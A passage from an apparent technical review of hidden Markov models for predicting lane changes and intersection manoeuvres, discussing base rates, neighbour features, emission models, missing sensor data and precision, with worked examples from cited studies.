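For predictions made 1.5 seconds or less ahead, however, the models that included surrounding vehicles did slightly worse than those that used only the target's own motion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training, which in some experiments reached its maximum number of iterations before the estimates had settled. A model with four features, four hidden states and three bell curves per feature and state has 143 free numbers to estimate, and adding two relative coordinates for each of eight neighbours raises that to 655. But a model whose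 estimates had settled could also do worse if it had fitted chance patterns in its training data, and the paper doesn't test for this. The extra features may also have added little so close to the manoeuvre, when the car's own sideways movement is usually visible.

### How rare manoeuvres become too easy to predict

Choosing the model with the highest likelihood ignores how common each manoeuvre is. Suppose that "keep" and "change" each have an HMM with one hidden state and the same chances of a drift as before. Each drift then favours "change" by a factor of seven, and each step without one favours "keep" by a factor of three. For a track of nine steps with four drifts, the likelihood under "change" is 7⁴ / 3⁵ = 9.9 times that under "keep", which clearly favours "change".

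In the US freeway recordings that Zhang and colleagues used, about one scene in a hundred contained a lane change. If the same holds for these tracks, the odds of a lane change before any measurement are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 9.9 gives about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%.

| Drifts in nine steps | Likelihood ratio, change to keep | Choice by likelihood alone | Probability of a lane change |
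|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | keep | 0.5% |
| 4 | 9.9 | change | 9% |
| 5 | 207 | change | 68% |

Counting tracks gives the same result. Among 10,000 tracks, 100 contain a lane change, and about 7 of those have exactly four drifts. Of the 9,900 lane-keeping tracks, about 74 have exactly four drifts. The likelihood rule predicts a lane change for all 81 and is correct for about 7.

The remedy is to multiply each likelihood by that manoeuvre's share of ordinary traffic before comparing the results. Leaving the shares out treats all manoeuvres as equally common, which gives the same decisions as using the correct shares and counting a missed lane change as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer might want to count missed lane changes as much worse than false alarms, but should choose the ratio deliberately.

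A single HMM represents the rarity of lane changes in its initial distribution π and transition matrix A. If drivers seldom go from "keep" to "change", it takes more evidence to make "change" the more probable state. However, A has this effect only if the model runs for long enough. In most of their experiments, Kılınç and colleagues used a filter window of 0.4 seconds, so the calculation for each frame starts ten frames earlier from equal probabilities of 1/3. With a four-second horizon, a left-change label lasts about 100 frames, so the chance of leaving that state is only about 1% per frame. Over ten frames without measurements, the probability of "left" would fall only from 0.33 to 0.30. With such a short window, the rarity of lane changes therefore has almost as little effect on the single model's predictions as on those of the separate models. This doesn't lower the single model's scores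 in their tests, because the test sets had as many lane changes as lane-keeping cases.

### When a driver changes their mind

The design with one model per manoeuvre compares how well each model fits the whole sequence, on the assumption that the driver performs a single manoeuvre throughout. If the driver keeps straight for a while and then decides to change lane, the early steps lower the estimated probability of a lane change.

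How much earlier observations count depends on the phases inside the model. With one hidden state per model, the comparison works like the fixed-intention method shown earlier: after 20 steps without a drift, it takes 12 drifts in a row before "change" has the higher likelihood. Suppose the change model has two phases instead. In the first, the car drifts as rarely as a lane-keeping car, and at each step it has a 20% chance of moving to the second, where the chance of a drift is 70%. The 20 quiet steps then favour "keep" by a factor of only about 60, instead of 3.5 billion, and "change" overtakes it at the third drift. This may partly explain why extra hidden states helped on the Beijing flyover, where a lane-change track covers 4.5 seconds and can begin before the car has moved sideways.

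Phases of this kind don't help when a driver abandons a lane change. In the models with one state each, three drifts make the track 343 times as likely under "change" as under "keep". The car must then travel straight for six steps before "keep" has the higher likelihood. In the earlier single-model example, the probability of "change" fell below one half after two straight steps, because A allows the driver to switch back. Engineers could train another model on abandoned lane changes, but they would first need to find enough examples. They could instead use only the last few seconds of movement, so that old drifts drop out of the calculation.

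Fan, He and colleagues (2021), in *A Driving Intention Prediction Method Considering Vehicle Interaction*, use a single model to follow a driver from one manoeuvre to the next. Its hidden states are keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and they trained it on NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks from US highways. In the rightward lane change they plot, the probability of "right" climbs to 1 before the car crosses the lane line. It stays there until the car nears the centre of the new lane, then falls as the probability of "keep" rises steeply. The probability of "left" remains at 0 throughout.

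Fan and colleagues label each recorded lane change by tracing it back from where the car crosses the line to where its heading angle falls below a threshold, which they treat as the start. Their model therefore recognises a lane change that is already under way, whereas the model of Kılınç and colleagues predicts one that may not have started. When Fan and colleagues added measurements of surrounding vehicles, their model recognised lane changes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds earlier on average than it did with the car's own motion alone.

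A model that allows for drivers changing their minds could also switch its prediction whenever a measurement is noisy. The transition matrix limits this by making a switch from one frame to the next improbable. In one test, Kılınç and colleagues compared their filter with a classifier that received the last 0.4 seconds of frames all at once. Accuracy was similar, but the filter's prediction switched between manoeuvres about a third less often.

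### Where a manoeuvre begins and ends

To train a separate model for each manoeuvre, researchers must first cut their recordings into pieces that each contain one manoeuvre. In the Beijing data, every lane-change track ends exactly when the car crosses the line. An autonomous vehicle can't cut its data this way because it can't tell in advance when a car will cross. It has to use the most recent few seconds, which may begin halfway through a lane change or end long before one. The models are therefore probably less accurate in traffic than on neatly cut tracks, unless their training also includes pieces cut at other points.

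*Driver behavior analysis and route recognition by Hidden Markov Models* (2008) describes two ways to model longer drives. One is to train models on isolated manoeuvres and then join them into a route. The other is to model the whole route at once and refine that model until it separates the route into manoeuvres automatically. Adding transition probabilities from the end of one manoeuvre to the start of the next joins the separate models into one large HMM, in which each manoeuvre has several phases. The two designs can therefore be combined, and the Viterbi algorithm can then locate the boundaries between manoeuvres. Hierarchical HMMs develop this idea further.

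A single HMM with one state per intention doesn't need the data cut into segments, because it updates its probabilities with every frame. Kılınç and colleagues tried filter windows from zero to unlimited length. With their more accurate emission model, an unlimited window lowered accuracy by less than 1% compared with no filtering and made the predictions steadier. Engineers can still choose a fixed window, as Fan and colleagues do by giving their model the same length of recent measurements at every moment.

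### Labels and training data

Separate models need only one label per sequence, such as "left change", and the Baum-Welch algorithm then finds the phases without further labels. For a single model whose states are the intentions, researchers usually label every frame so that the states match the intentions. This takes little work with drone recordings, because a program can do it. If people have to mark the start and end of every manoeuvre on video, as some studies of intersections required, both designs take a lot of work.

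Separate models usually have more parameters to estimate. With four features, three manoeuvre models of the size described above have 429 free parameters in total, while a single three-state model with the same kind of emission model has 104. Each separate model is also trained only on examples of its own manoeuvre, so the model for the rarest manoeuvre is the least reliable. The single model has a similar weakness in its transition matrix, because each recorded lane change gives only one example of a switch from "keep" to "change".

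The extra numbers let the separate models represent the order of events within a lane change, such as a slow start followed by faster sideways movement. A single model with one state per intention uses the same distribution of measurements for the whole manoeuvre. Separate models are also easier to extend. To add U-turns, for example, an engineer trains one more HMM and leaves the others alone, whereas a single model also needs new transition probabilities between U-turns and the other states. In either design, as Deng and Söffker point out, the engineer has to choose the number of hidden states before training.

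### Turning, going straight and stopping

At intersections, researchers have mostly asked whether a driver will turn left, turn right, go straight or stop. In one line of this work, which began at Ohio State University, Gadepally, Krishnamurthy and Ozguner (2014) divide the problem into two layers in *A Framework for Estimating Driver Decisions Near Intersections*. The upper layer contains the driver's discrete decisions, such as whether to stop, and the lower layer contains the car's continuous motion that follows from them. If the driver decides to stop, for example, the car slows down and then comes to a standstill. HMMs estimate the decision from filtered measurements of the motion. The researchers tested this method against simple classifiers near intersections and called the results promising.

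*A Framework for Estimating Long Term Driver Behavior* (Gadepally and Krishnamurthy, 2016) explains the system in more detail and extends it to longer drives. Each decision in the upper layer is an HMM with its own hidden states, and the system predicts the decision whose HMM has the highest likelihood, so this is the design with separate models. To collect data, participants drove a 2012 Honda Accord around Columbus, Ohio, with a satellite positioning unit, three cameras and a connection to the car's internal electronics. The electronics supplied readings such as brake pressure and steering-wheel angle, which another vehicle can't observe from outside. The researchers assume that an autonomous vehicle could get the measurements the models need from its own sensors or by radio.

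In the extended version, the set of models depends on the type of road. Near an intersection, the system compares models for going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. On a highway, it replaces the turns with lane changes. Removing a model amounts to giving its manoeuvre a prior probability of zero, so this crudely adds the priors that choosing by likelihood leaves out. If the system gets the road type wrong, no measurement can correct the mistake. Early in a 6.5-minute test drive through the city, the car turned right while the system still classed its position as ordinary road. The system had no right-turn model to choose, and it reported "straight".

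The system switched to its intersection models about 100 feet (30 metres) before the intersection. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, so the system could not predict a turn any earlier. It also discarded the earlier measurements at each switch, which the researchers list as a limitation. On the same drive, it missed a left lane change. On a highway drive with seven lane changes, it recognised some slightly late.

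Gadepally and Krishnamurthy introduced the switching partly because their system had trouble with long sequences. They argue that the chance of staying in any state shrinks towards zero over many steps, so a model will eventually leave "straight" whatever the car does. But their calculation includes only the transition probabilities, and a full HMM also uses the measurements at every step. If the chance of staying in "straight" is 0.98 per step, readings that fit "straight" just over 2% better than the alternative offset the loss. So the problem should arise only when the measurements hardly distinguish between the manoeuvres.

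Amsalu, Homaifar and colleagues measured the accuracy of this method in 2015 by testing four HMMs on data from the same Ohio State project. They had 50 manoeuvres: 18 straight crossings, 6 left turns, 5 right turns and 21 stops. Each ran from six seconds before the car entered the intersection to five seconds after. The models used the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate to make a prediction every tenth of a second, and were correct at 62.03% of the time steps in the test set. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, was correct at 97.90%.

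The HMMs' errors show a pattern:

| Manoeuvre | Actual time steps | Time steps predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 654 | 476 | 361 |
| Left turn | 218 | 324 | 174 |
| Right turn | 181 | 405 | 142 |
| Stop | 759 | 607 | 447 |

The HMMs predicted right turns more than twice as often as they occurred, and only 35% of those predictions were correct. They predicted the two common manoeuvres too rarely. Choosing a manoeuvre by likelihood alone, without accounting for how common it is, would tend to cause these errors, but it probably doesn't explain them fully. Stops were only about four times as common as right turns, and a model trained on parts of five right turns is likely to be poor anyway.

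The support vector machine's 97.90% is also less impressive than it looks, because Amsalu and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by time step rather than by manoeuvre. A right turn has about 109 steps, so the 181 right-turn steps in the test set can't be a whole number of turns, and other steps from the same turns must have been in the training set. The classifier received summaries of each car's motion so far, such as its average and maximum speed, which barely change within a tenth of a second. It could therefore score well by recognising turns it had already seen. Many test steps also came after the car had entered the intersection, when a turn is often obvious. The comparison doesn't show how either method would perform on new drivers approaching an intersection.

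Deng and Söffker cite a study in which an HMM reached 82% to 90% when predicting lane changes, turns and stops, so HMMs can exceed 62%. They also describe a general problem with choosing a manoeuvre by likelihood. When the measurements are not distinctive, the models' log-likelihoods are close together, so similar manoeuvres are hard to tell apart. For example, a car slowing down 40 metres before a junction may be about to stop or to turn.

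*Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data* (Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues) uses HMMs and support vector machines to classify drivers as compliant or violating. *Modeling Driver Behavior near Intersections in Hidden Markov Model* (Li, He and colleagues, 2016) studies the dilemma zone, the stretch before a traffic light where a driver who sees it turn yellow can neither stop comfortably nor be sure of getting through.

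In *Turn Prediction at Generalized Intersections*, Tang, Khokhar and Gupta (2015) looked for a way to predict turns at intersections of any layout. They combined the car's past movement with lane-level maps and tested several methods, including an HMM, on 375 real turning tracks. A lane map can help a lot, because a car in a right-turn lane will usually turn right. But the other car in the Cruise collision went straight from such a lane, and its speed suggested that it might not turn.

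*Modeling Driver Intent in Potential Right Turning Scenarios* (2020) used speed, acceleration, the brake pedal and the speed limit to predict whether drivers at T-intersections would turn right or go straight. It recommends using these predictions as a cue to drive more cautiously, and warns that the crash risk would be too high if a vehicle relied on them alone.

Neural networks now do much of this task. *EMT* (2025) mentions several intersection predictors that use long short-term memory networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. The categories have changed less than the methods. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) still assigns probabilities to turning left, going straight and turning right, and adds a second set for accelerating, holding speed and slowing down. *Socially-Aware Autonomous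 Driving* (2025) describes an HMM that predicts not only which way a driver will go at an intersection but also whether the driver will yield.

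## What the model observes: the car's own motion, its neighbours and missing measurements

A car's own instruments record how its driver uses the pedals and steering wheel, and a cabin camera can follow the driver's head. Another vehicle can observe only the results, namely the car's position, speed and sideways drift, and how much room it has. An HMM can use either kind of measurement, but accuracy achieved with pedal data is weak evidence of how well an autonomous vehicle in the next lane would do.

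### The view from inside the car

Pentland and Liu (1999), in *Modeling and Prediction of Human Behavior*, described driving as a set of simple motion models with a Markov chain that switches between them. They predicted drivers' next action with 95% accuracy from their first preparatory movements. Zhang and colleagues, who review this early work, give the accuracy as 93.3% for 47 recorded lane changes and list the data as acceleration, braking and steering. They also mention a neural network that used heartbeat, skin response and breathing to predict lane changes about two seconds before the car crossed the line.

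Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015), in *Car that Knows Before You Do*, measured how much a view of the driver adds. They put cameras in the private cars of ten people, who drove 1,180 miles over two months. From the video they marked 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 stretches of straight driving. One HMM received only the driver's head movements. Another received the car's speed, whether there was a lane on either side, and whether the map showed a junction or exit within 15 metres. A third received everything. The results for lane changes were:

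| Measurements | Predicted lane changes that were correct | Actual lane changes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, lanes and map | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Head movements | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Both | 80.9% | 79.6% |

For turns, however, the HMM that used speed, lanes and the map did better, predicting 66.6% of them against 60.1% for the HMM that used head movements. A map shows where a turn is possible, and Jain and colleagues note that drivers in turn-only lanes tend to give few visual cues.

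These figures probably overstate what an autonomous vehicle loses by not seeing the other driver's head. The HMM without head movements had no data on sideways motion or on other cars, both of which a nearby vehicle can measure. The camera software also lost track of the face in 6% of the manoeuvres because the light changed, and the researchers left out eye gaze because it was still too hard to estimate reliably.

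### If the human-driven car shares its controls

A human-driven car could send its pedal and steering data to the autonomous vehicle by radio. In *Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic of Manned and Unmanned Vehicles*, Lu, Hossain and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. They trained six HMMs, one each for slowing down, braking, accelerating, driving normally, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. The two lane-change models use speed, steering-wheel angle and lateral position, and the other four use speed and both pedal positions. Each model receives 30 readings taken 33 milliseconds apart, or about one second of driving.

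The system recognised 86.73% of 4,197 such sequences. It did best on accelerating (94%) and worst on braking (78%) and slowing down (79%), which may be hard to tell apart. This is weaker evidence than 4,197 separate actions would provide, because volunteers performed each action only ten times and the sequences overlap. If they didn't overlap, the 278 braking sequences would mean each braking action lasted almost half a minute.

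Another problem is that the system chooses between actions by comparing the likelihoods from all six HMMs, although Bayes' rule requires the models being compared to explain the same measurements. A braking model gives the probability of a series of pedal readings, and a lane-change model gives the probability of a series of steering readings. If one model sorts its readings into more groups than another, its probabilities will tend to be smaller whatever the driver does.

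Lu and colleagues then tested the use of the shared data in merging. An autonomous car and a car driven by a volunteer travelled side by side at 15 m/s, and the autonomous car had to move into the volunteer's lane. The system controlled the autonomous car and advised the volunteer on speed. With recognition switched on, the system inferred from the volunteer's actions whether they were following the advice. If they weren't, the autonomous car sped up notably faster instead of waiting for them to cooperate. In ten runs under each condition, the cars reached a safe distance sooner with recognition on, whether or not the volunteer followed the advice.

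Pedal data gives an autonomous vehicle earlier notice of a nearby car's speed change because the driver's foot moves first. It doesn't reveal a lane change the driver hasn't begun, and it is available only from cars with the right equipment. For all other cars, the autonomous vehicle has to rely on its own sensors.

### A drift towards an occupied lane

Zhang and colleagues plot a case in which the target vehicle drifts to the right for about a second while another vehicle occupies the lane there. A model that receives only the target's own motion predicts a lane change. A model that also receives the positions of the surrounding vehicles can take into account that the driver has no room to change lane.

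In the earlier two-state example, a drift had a probability of 0.7 under "change" and 0.1 under "keep". Suppose the next lane is blocked 40% of the time when a driver intends to keep the lane but only 2% of the time when the driver intends to change, and that drifting and blockage are independent for a given intention. A drift towards a blocked lane then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 under "change" and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 under "keep". The drift alone favours "change" by a factor of seven, but the two measurements together favour "keep" by a factor of almost three. If "change" starts with a probability of 0.05, its probability after one drift is 27% without the blockage measurement and 2% when the lane is known to be blocked.

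This calculation treats the blocked lane as an effect of the driver's intention, like the drift. In reality, the traffic mostly influences the driver. The emission model can still use the blockage as evidence, because it relies only on blocked lanes being rarer when drivers are about to change lanes.

Zhang and colleagues gave their full model eleven measurements: the target's forward speed, sideways speed and distance from the lane line, plus the distance and speed difference to each of four surrounding vehicles. They compared it with a model that had only the first three. Both models used HMMs with Gaussian mixtures. The researchers set each model's threshold to allow a false positive rate of 5% on the training data.

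| Freeway | Lane changes recognised, own motion only | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| I-80 | 69.7% | 83.5% |
| US-101 | 74.4% | 79.0% |

False positive rates on the test data were slightly above 5%, at 6.9% to 9.4%, and the model with neighbours had the lower rate on both freeways. The researchers repeated the test five times on each freeway with different parts of the data, and the model without neighbours recognised more lane changes in three of the ten rounds. Liu and colleagues also found that including neighbours helped on the Beijing flyover, except shortly before the manoeuvre.

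### From four measurements to 28

In August 2026, Kılınç and colleagues published a more systematic test of which measurements help. They used highD, a set of vehicle tracks that a drone recorded above German highways in daylight and sunny weather. It covers about 45,000 kilometres of driving. Using the three-state HMM described earlier, they compared four sets of measurements:

| Set | Contents | Measurements |
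|---|---|---|
| Own motion | Forward and sideways speed and acceleration | 4 |
| Compact | The above, plus distance and speed difference to six neighbours | 16 |
| Full | The above, plus the same for the two vehicles alongside | 20 |
| Full with flags | The above, plus a yes-or-no value for whether each of the eight positions is occupied | 28 |

The six neighbours are the vehicles ahead of and behind the target in its lane and in the lane on either side. None of the sets includes the target's distance from the lane line, which Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used. The measurements of the car's own motion are therefore the same whether it is waiting at the edge of its lane or driving straight down the middle.

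With Gaussian mixtures as the emission model, including neighbours made the predictions worse. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on "keep", "left" and "right" cases, was 91.0% at a four-second horizon with the four measurements of the car's own motion and 89.8% with the compact set, which includes neighbours. Most of the loss came from drivers who kept their lane, whom the model recognised 96.9% of the time without neighbours and 92.9% with them.

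The test set contained only about 480 cases, 160 of each kind, and the researchers averaged the results over three random selections. A difference of 1.2 percentage points is about six cases per selection, which on its own could easily be chance. But the smaller set did better at all six horizons, from one to six seconds, so the effect is probably real.

Including data on neighbours generally improved gradient boosting's predictions, especially at longer horizons. One would expect this if a slow lorry ahead makes a driver want to change lane several seconds before the car starts to drift. With the compact set of 16 measurements, balanced accuracy was a little over 94% at four seconds. Adding more measurements did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so Kılınç and colleagues dropped the vehicles alongside.

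That result is surprising because the prediction in the blocked-lane example depended on a vehicle in the next lane. Drivers who drift towards an occupied lane may be too rare to affect an average over 160 lane-keeping cases. An engineer concerned about false alarms in dense traffic would want to test cases of such drifting separately before leaving the measurement out.

### Why Gaussian mixtures struggle with many measurements

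A Gaussian mixture has to describe how all the measurements vary together under each intention. A single bell curve for n measurements has n averages and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. Kılınç and colleagues used three bell curves per intention, so each intention has 44 numbers to estimate with four measurements, 458 with 16 and 1,304 with 28. As more numbers have to be estimated, the estimates become less reliable and the fitting procedure may become numerically unstable.

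Errors also multiply. If a mixture gets the relative likelihood of each of the twelve neighbour measurements wrong by 20%, always in the same direction and independently of the others, the errors together distort the comparison between two intentions by a factor of 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9. They would outweigh the drift in the earlier example, which changes the odds by a factor of seven.

The way highD marks an empty position may make the problem worse. If there is no car behind in the left lane, for example, the distance defaults to 250 metres and the speed difference to zero. Many frames then have exactly the same two values, which creates a spike in the data that a bell curve describes poorly.

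### How a classifier becomes an emission model

Gradient boosting estimates the probability of each intention given the current measurements, P(Iₜ | Oₜ), without modelling how the measurements themselves are distributed. It adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. If the distance to the car behind has no bearing on the driver's intention, the trees can leave it out, whereas a mixture model must still include it.

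The HMM's update rule, however, needs the reverse, P(Oₜ | Iₜ). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Oₜ | Iₜ) = P(Iₜ | Oₜ) × P(Oₜ) / P(Iₜ)

P(Oₜ) is the same for all three intentions, so it cancels when the update normalises the results. It is therefore enough to divide the classifier's probability for each intention by P(Iₜ), that intention's share of the classifier's training data. Speech recognition researchers were already combining neural networks with HMMs this way in the 1990s.

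Suppose half the training examples are "keep", a quarter "left" and a quarter "right". For a new frame, the classifier gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Before this frame, the HMM's predicted probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| | Keep | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Divided by share in training data | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Multiplied by the HMM's prediction | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

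The classifier gives "keep" the highest probability, but the division shows that the measurements are evidence for "left" and raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.08. Without the division, the probability of "left" would fall to 0.04, because the calculation would count the greater frequency of "keep" twice, once in the classifier's output and again in the HMM's prediction.

The class shares must come from the training data, even if they are far from those on the road. Kılınç and colleagues trained their classifier on equal numbers of lane-keeping and lane-changing examples, so its output reflects that mix. Dividing that output by the real share of lane changes, which is much smaller, would inflate the evidence for a lane change in every frame.

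Dropping P(Oₜ) discards information about how unusual a measurement is. A Gaussian mixture can assign a low likelihood to a measurement under all three intentions, which is a sign that the situation is unlike anything in the training data. The divided classifier output only compares the intentions with each other, so it can't show this. It also offers no direct way to handle a missing measurement.

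### When a neighbour is out of sight

The drone above the highway could see every car, but an autonomous vehicle senses traffic from the road, where a lorry may hide the car beyond it. The vehicle then needs a way to handle the missing measurements.

One option is to integrate them out, which means adding up the likelihood over every value that the hidden measurement could have had:

P(seen | Iₜ) = ∫ P(seen, hidden | Iₜ) d(hidden)

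With a Gaussian mixture, the program can integrate out missing measurements without computing an integral. It deletes their means, variances and covariances and uses what remains, so the result depends only on what the vehicle has observed.

The other option is to fill the gap with a number. Kılınç and colleagues tried the default value for an empty position, the average from the training data, and the last value seen. The default is risky because it makes a hidden car look like an absent one. In the blocked-lane example, one drift gives the following results for a starting probability of 0.05:

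| What the vehicle knows about the next lane | Odds of "change" multiplied by | Probability of "change" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.35 | 2% |
| Hidden, integrated out | 7 | 27% |
| Hidden, filled in as empty | 11.4 | 38% |

Recording an unseen lane as empty makes a lane change seem more likely. A separate code for "not seen" would distinguish unseen lanes from empty ones, but Kılınç and colleagues did not test one.

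Speech recognition has a similar problem when noise masks part of a sound. In *Handling Missing and Unreliable Information in Speech Recognition*, Green, Barker and colleagues (2001) adapted HMMs to classify incomplete data, and they see the approach's main advantage as assuming little about the noise. Integrating out hidden vehicles has the same advantage, because engineers can train the mixture on complete data without knowing how often the sensors will fail. They do have to assume that a failure carries no information. On a real road it may carry some, because a view is more often blocked in heavy traffic, when drivers also change lanes differently.

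### More missing data, better predictions

To test these options, Kılınç and colleagues deleted neighbours from the highD data at random, removing both the distance and the speed difference for each one. In one version, they chose the deletions independently in every frame. In the other, a deleted neighbour stayed missing for one second on average, which is closer to what happens when a lorry blocks the view. The table gives balanced accuracy at a four-second horizon when none, 40% or 80% of the neighbour data is missing.

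| Emission model and treatment of gaps | 0% missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, integrated out | 89.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gaussian mixture, own motion only | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Gradient boosting, default value | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Gradient boosting, average value | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| Gradient boosting, last value seen | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.1% |

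The Gaussian mixture performed better when neighbour data was missing. Kılınç and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with many dimensions. Each hidden neighbour removes two measurements, so with 80% of the neighbour data missing, an average frame contains 6.4 measurements instead of 16, and fewer poorly estimated numbers enter the calculation.

But the mixture with gaps also did better than the one that used only the car's own motion, so the neighbour data must have been somewhat useful. Repetition may be part of the explanation. A car's neighbours barely change in the 0.4 seconds the filter covers, so with complete data the HMM counts nearly the same neighbour measurements eleven times, as if they were independent evidence. With 80% missing at random, it counts each neighbour about twice. This would fit with the mixture doing noticeably worse when neighbours disappeared for longer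 periods than when the missing measurements were drawn independently for each frame. With longer gaps, the HMM gets measurements of some neighbours in all eleven frames and of others in none.

Either way, the improvement suggests that the mixture uses neighbour data poorly. Even at its best, the mixture was about two percentage points below gradient boosting with the last value seen.

Filling in missing measurements with the last recorded value worked well because that value was rarely old. When each frame has an independent 80% chance of being missing, the last sighting is on average four frames, or 0.16 seconds, old. Even after a second, a neighbour travelling 5 m/s faster than the target has moved only five metres relative to it. A car hidden behind a lorry for ten seconds would be a harder test. The last value also doesn't help when a car arrives unseen, because the sensors last recorded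 an empty space.

The gradient boosting models had another advantage, because Kılınç and colleagues trained them partly on data with artificial gaps but trained the mixture only on complete data. Training with gaps made a large difference when much of the data was missing and was filled in with default or average values. If engineers can't predict what kinds of gaps the sensors will produce, the comparison may be less favourable to gradient boosting than the table suggests.

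### A full blackout

In these tests the vehicle always had the target's own speed and acceleration. Kılınç and colleagues also tested the Gaussian mixture with interruptions that removed those measurements as well. Balanced accuracy fell to roughly 65% with short filter windows but was around 85% with windows of 3.2 seconds or more.

The difference comes from the update rule. When every measurement is missing, integrating them out gives a likelihood of 1 for each intention, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Only the prediction step with the transition matrix remains, so the HMM carries its last estimate forward and the estimate gradually weakens. At a four-second horizon, the chance of leaving "left" is about 1% per frame, so a probability of 0.9 before the interruption is still about 0.7 one second later.

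The HMM can do this only if its window extends back to before the interruption. If the window is 0.4 seconds long, a longer interruption leaves no measurements in it, and the HMM cannot use what the sensors recorded earlier. A longer window reduces accuracy very little when the sensors are working, so there is little reason to choose a short one for a vehicle whose view may be interrupted.

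## How early and how reliably the intention is recognised

With gradient boosting as its emission model, the HMM of Kılınç and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of about 94% at a four-second horizon, meaning that it predicted whether a car would change lane within the next four seconds. The prediction time is how long before the manoeuvre the model makes that prediction. The researchers tested each lane change at one random moment in the four seconds before it, so the prediction time was under two seconds in about half the tests, when many of the cars were probably already moving sideways. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't mean that the model recognised 94% of lane changes four seconds in advance.

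### What the rates measure

Besides the prediction time, four rates appear in most studies:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of actual lane changes that the model announces.
- The false positive rate is the share of lane-keeping cases in which the model wrongly announces a lane change.
- Precision is the share of announced lane changes that really happen.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right.

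Accuracy alone can be a worthless measure of how well a model recognises lane changes. The I-80 freeway recordings that Zhang and colleagues used contain 538 lane-change scenes and 50,505 lane-keeping scenes. A program that always predicts lane keeping would be right 98.9% of the time but would never warn of a lane change.

A true positive rate alone is not enough to judge a model, because it depends on a threshold that the engineer chooses. With a lower threshold, the model catches more lane changes and catches them earlier, but it also raises more false alarms. Comparing two models requires the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the prediction time, all at the same threshold.

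### Two freeways at rush hour

The 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues reports more of these numbers than many later studies. The recordings cover 45 minutes on each of two US freeways, I-80 in the late afternoon and US-101 in the morning. Traffic was slow. In the researchers' simulation on the same recordings, the following car averaged about 23 km/h on I-80.

The system has one HMM for lane changes and another for lane keeping, each with three hidden states that follow one another in a fixed order. It announces a lane change when the likelihood ratio

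R = P(O₁, …, Oₜ | change) / P(O₁, …, Oₜ | keep)

exceeds a threshold. For I-80, the researchers used all 538 lane-change scenes and an equal number of randomly chosen lane-keeping scenes. They split these into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. For the version with neighbours, the true positive rate of 83.5% and false positive rate of 6.9% work out at 449 lane changes recognised and 37 false alarms.

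They also measured the warning time, from the moment the system announced a lane change, and kept to it, until the car crossed the line:

| Freeway | Average length of a lane-change scene | Warning, own motion only | Warning, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-80 | 6.2 s | 3.1 s | 4.4 s |
| US-101 | 8.0 s | 2.6 s | 4.7 s |

The average warning of 4.4 seconds covers only lane changes that the system recognised, and the true positive rate of 83.5% appears to apply to whole scenes, right up to the crossing. The two figures therefore don't mean that the system recognises 83.5% of lane changes 4.4 seconds ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of the true positive rate against prediction time, the rate is about 80% half a second before the crossing and about 60% four seconds before it.

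Even so, four seconds' warning is long compared with the 1.6 seconds of sideways movement typical before a wheel touched the line at Xi'an. Some of the difference may come from information about neighbouring cars, since a gap opening beside a slow lane can signal a lane change before the car starts to drift. But the version that used only the car's own motion also gave about three seconds' warning. Cars in a traffic jam may move across more slowly, and the way the researchers cut the scenes probably also lengthened the warning.

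### When lane changes are rare

Half the scenes in the I-80 test were lane changes, whereas in the full recordings only about one in a hundred was. If the same error rates hold for all the scenes, the system would raise these alarms:

| Scene | Number of scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 538 | 449 |
| Lane keeping | 50,505 | 3,475 |

Only 449 of the 3,924 alarms would be correct, so precision would fall from the paper's reported 92% to 11%. The same calculation for US-101 gives 10%.

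It is reasonable to assume that the error rates carry over, because the researchers picked the lane-keeping scenes at random. But there were only 37 false alarms, so by chance alone the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 9%, with precision falling from 15% to 9% as that rate rises.

A lane-keeping scene on I-80 lasts about six seconds, so a vehicle watching one neighbour would get a false alarm roughly every 90 seconds. If it watched four, it would get one about every 22 seconds. That rate may be acceptable if the vehicle responds by easing off the accelerator slightly, but not if it brakes.

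For half the alarms to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%. Because lane changes are rare in practice, *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (2019) sets each classifier's threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%, then compares how early the classifiers detect lane changes.

How rare lane changes are depends on the data and on what counts as a case. According to *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (2020), the target vehicle is about to change lane in 2.6% of samples from NGSIM, the collection that includes both freeways, but in 8.2% of samples from a set recorded on board a vehicle. If s is the share of cases with a lane change, precision is

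s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula to the I-80 result and to the best model of Kılınç and colleagues, which recognised about 92.6% of lane changes at a four-second horizon and raised false alarms in 1.7% of lane-keeping cases.

| Share of cases with a lane change | Precision, HMM on I-80 | Precision, HMM with gradient boosting on highD |
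|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 8.2% | 52% | 83% |
| 2.6% | 24% | 59% |
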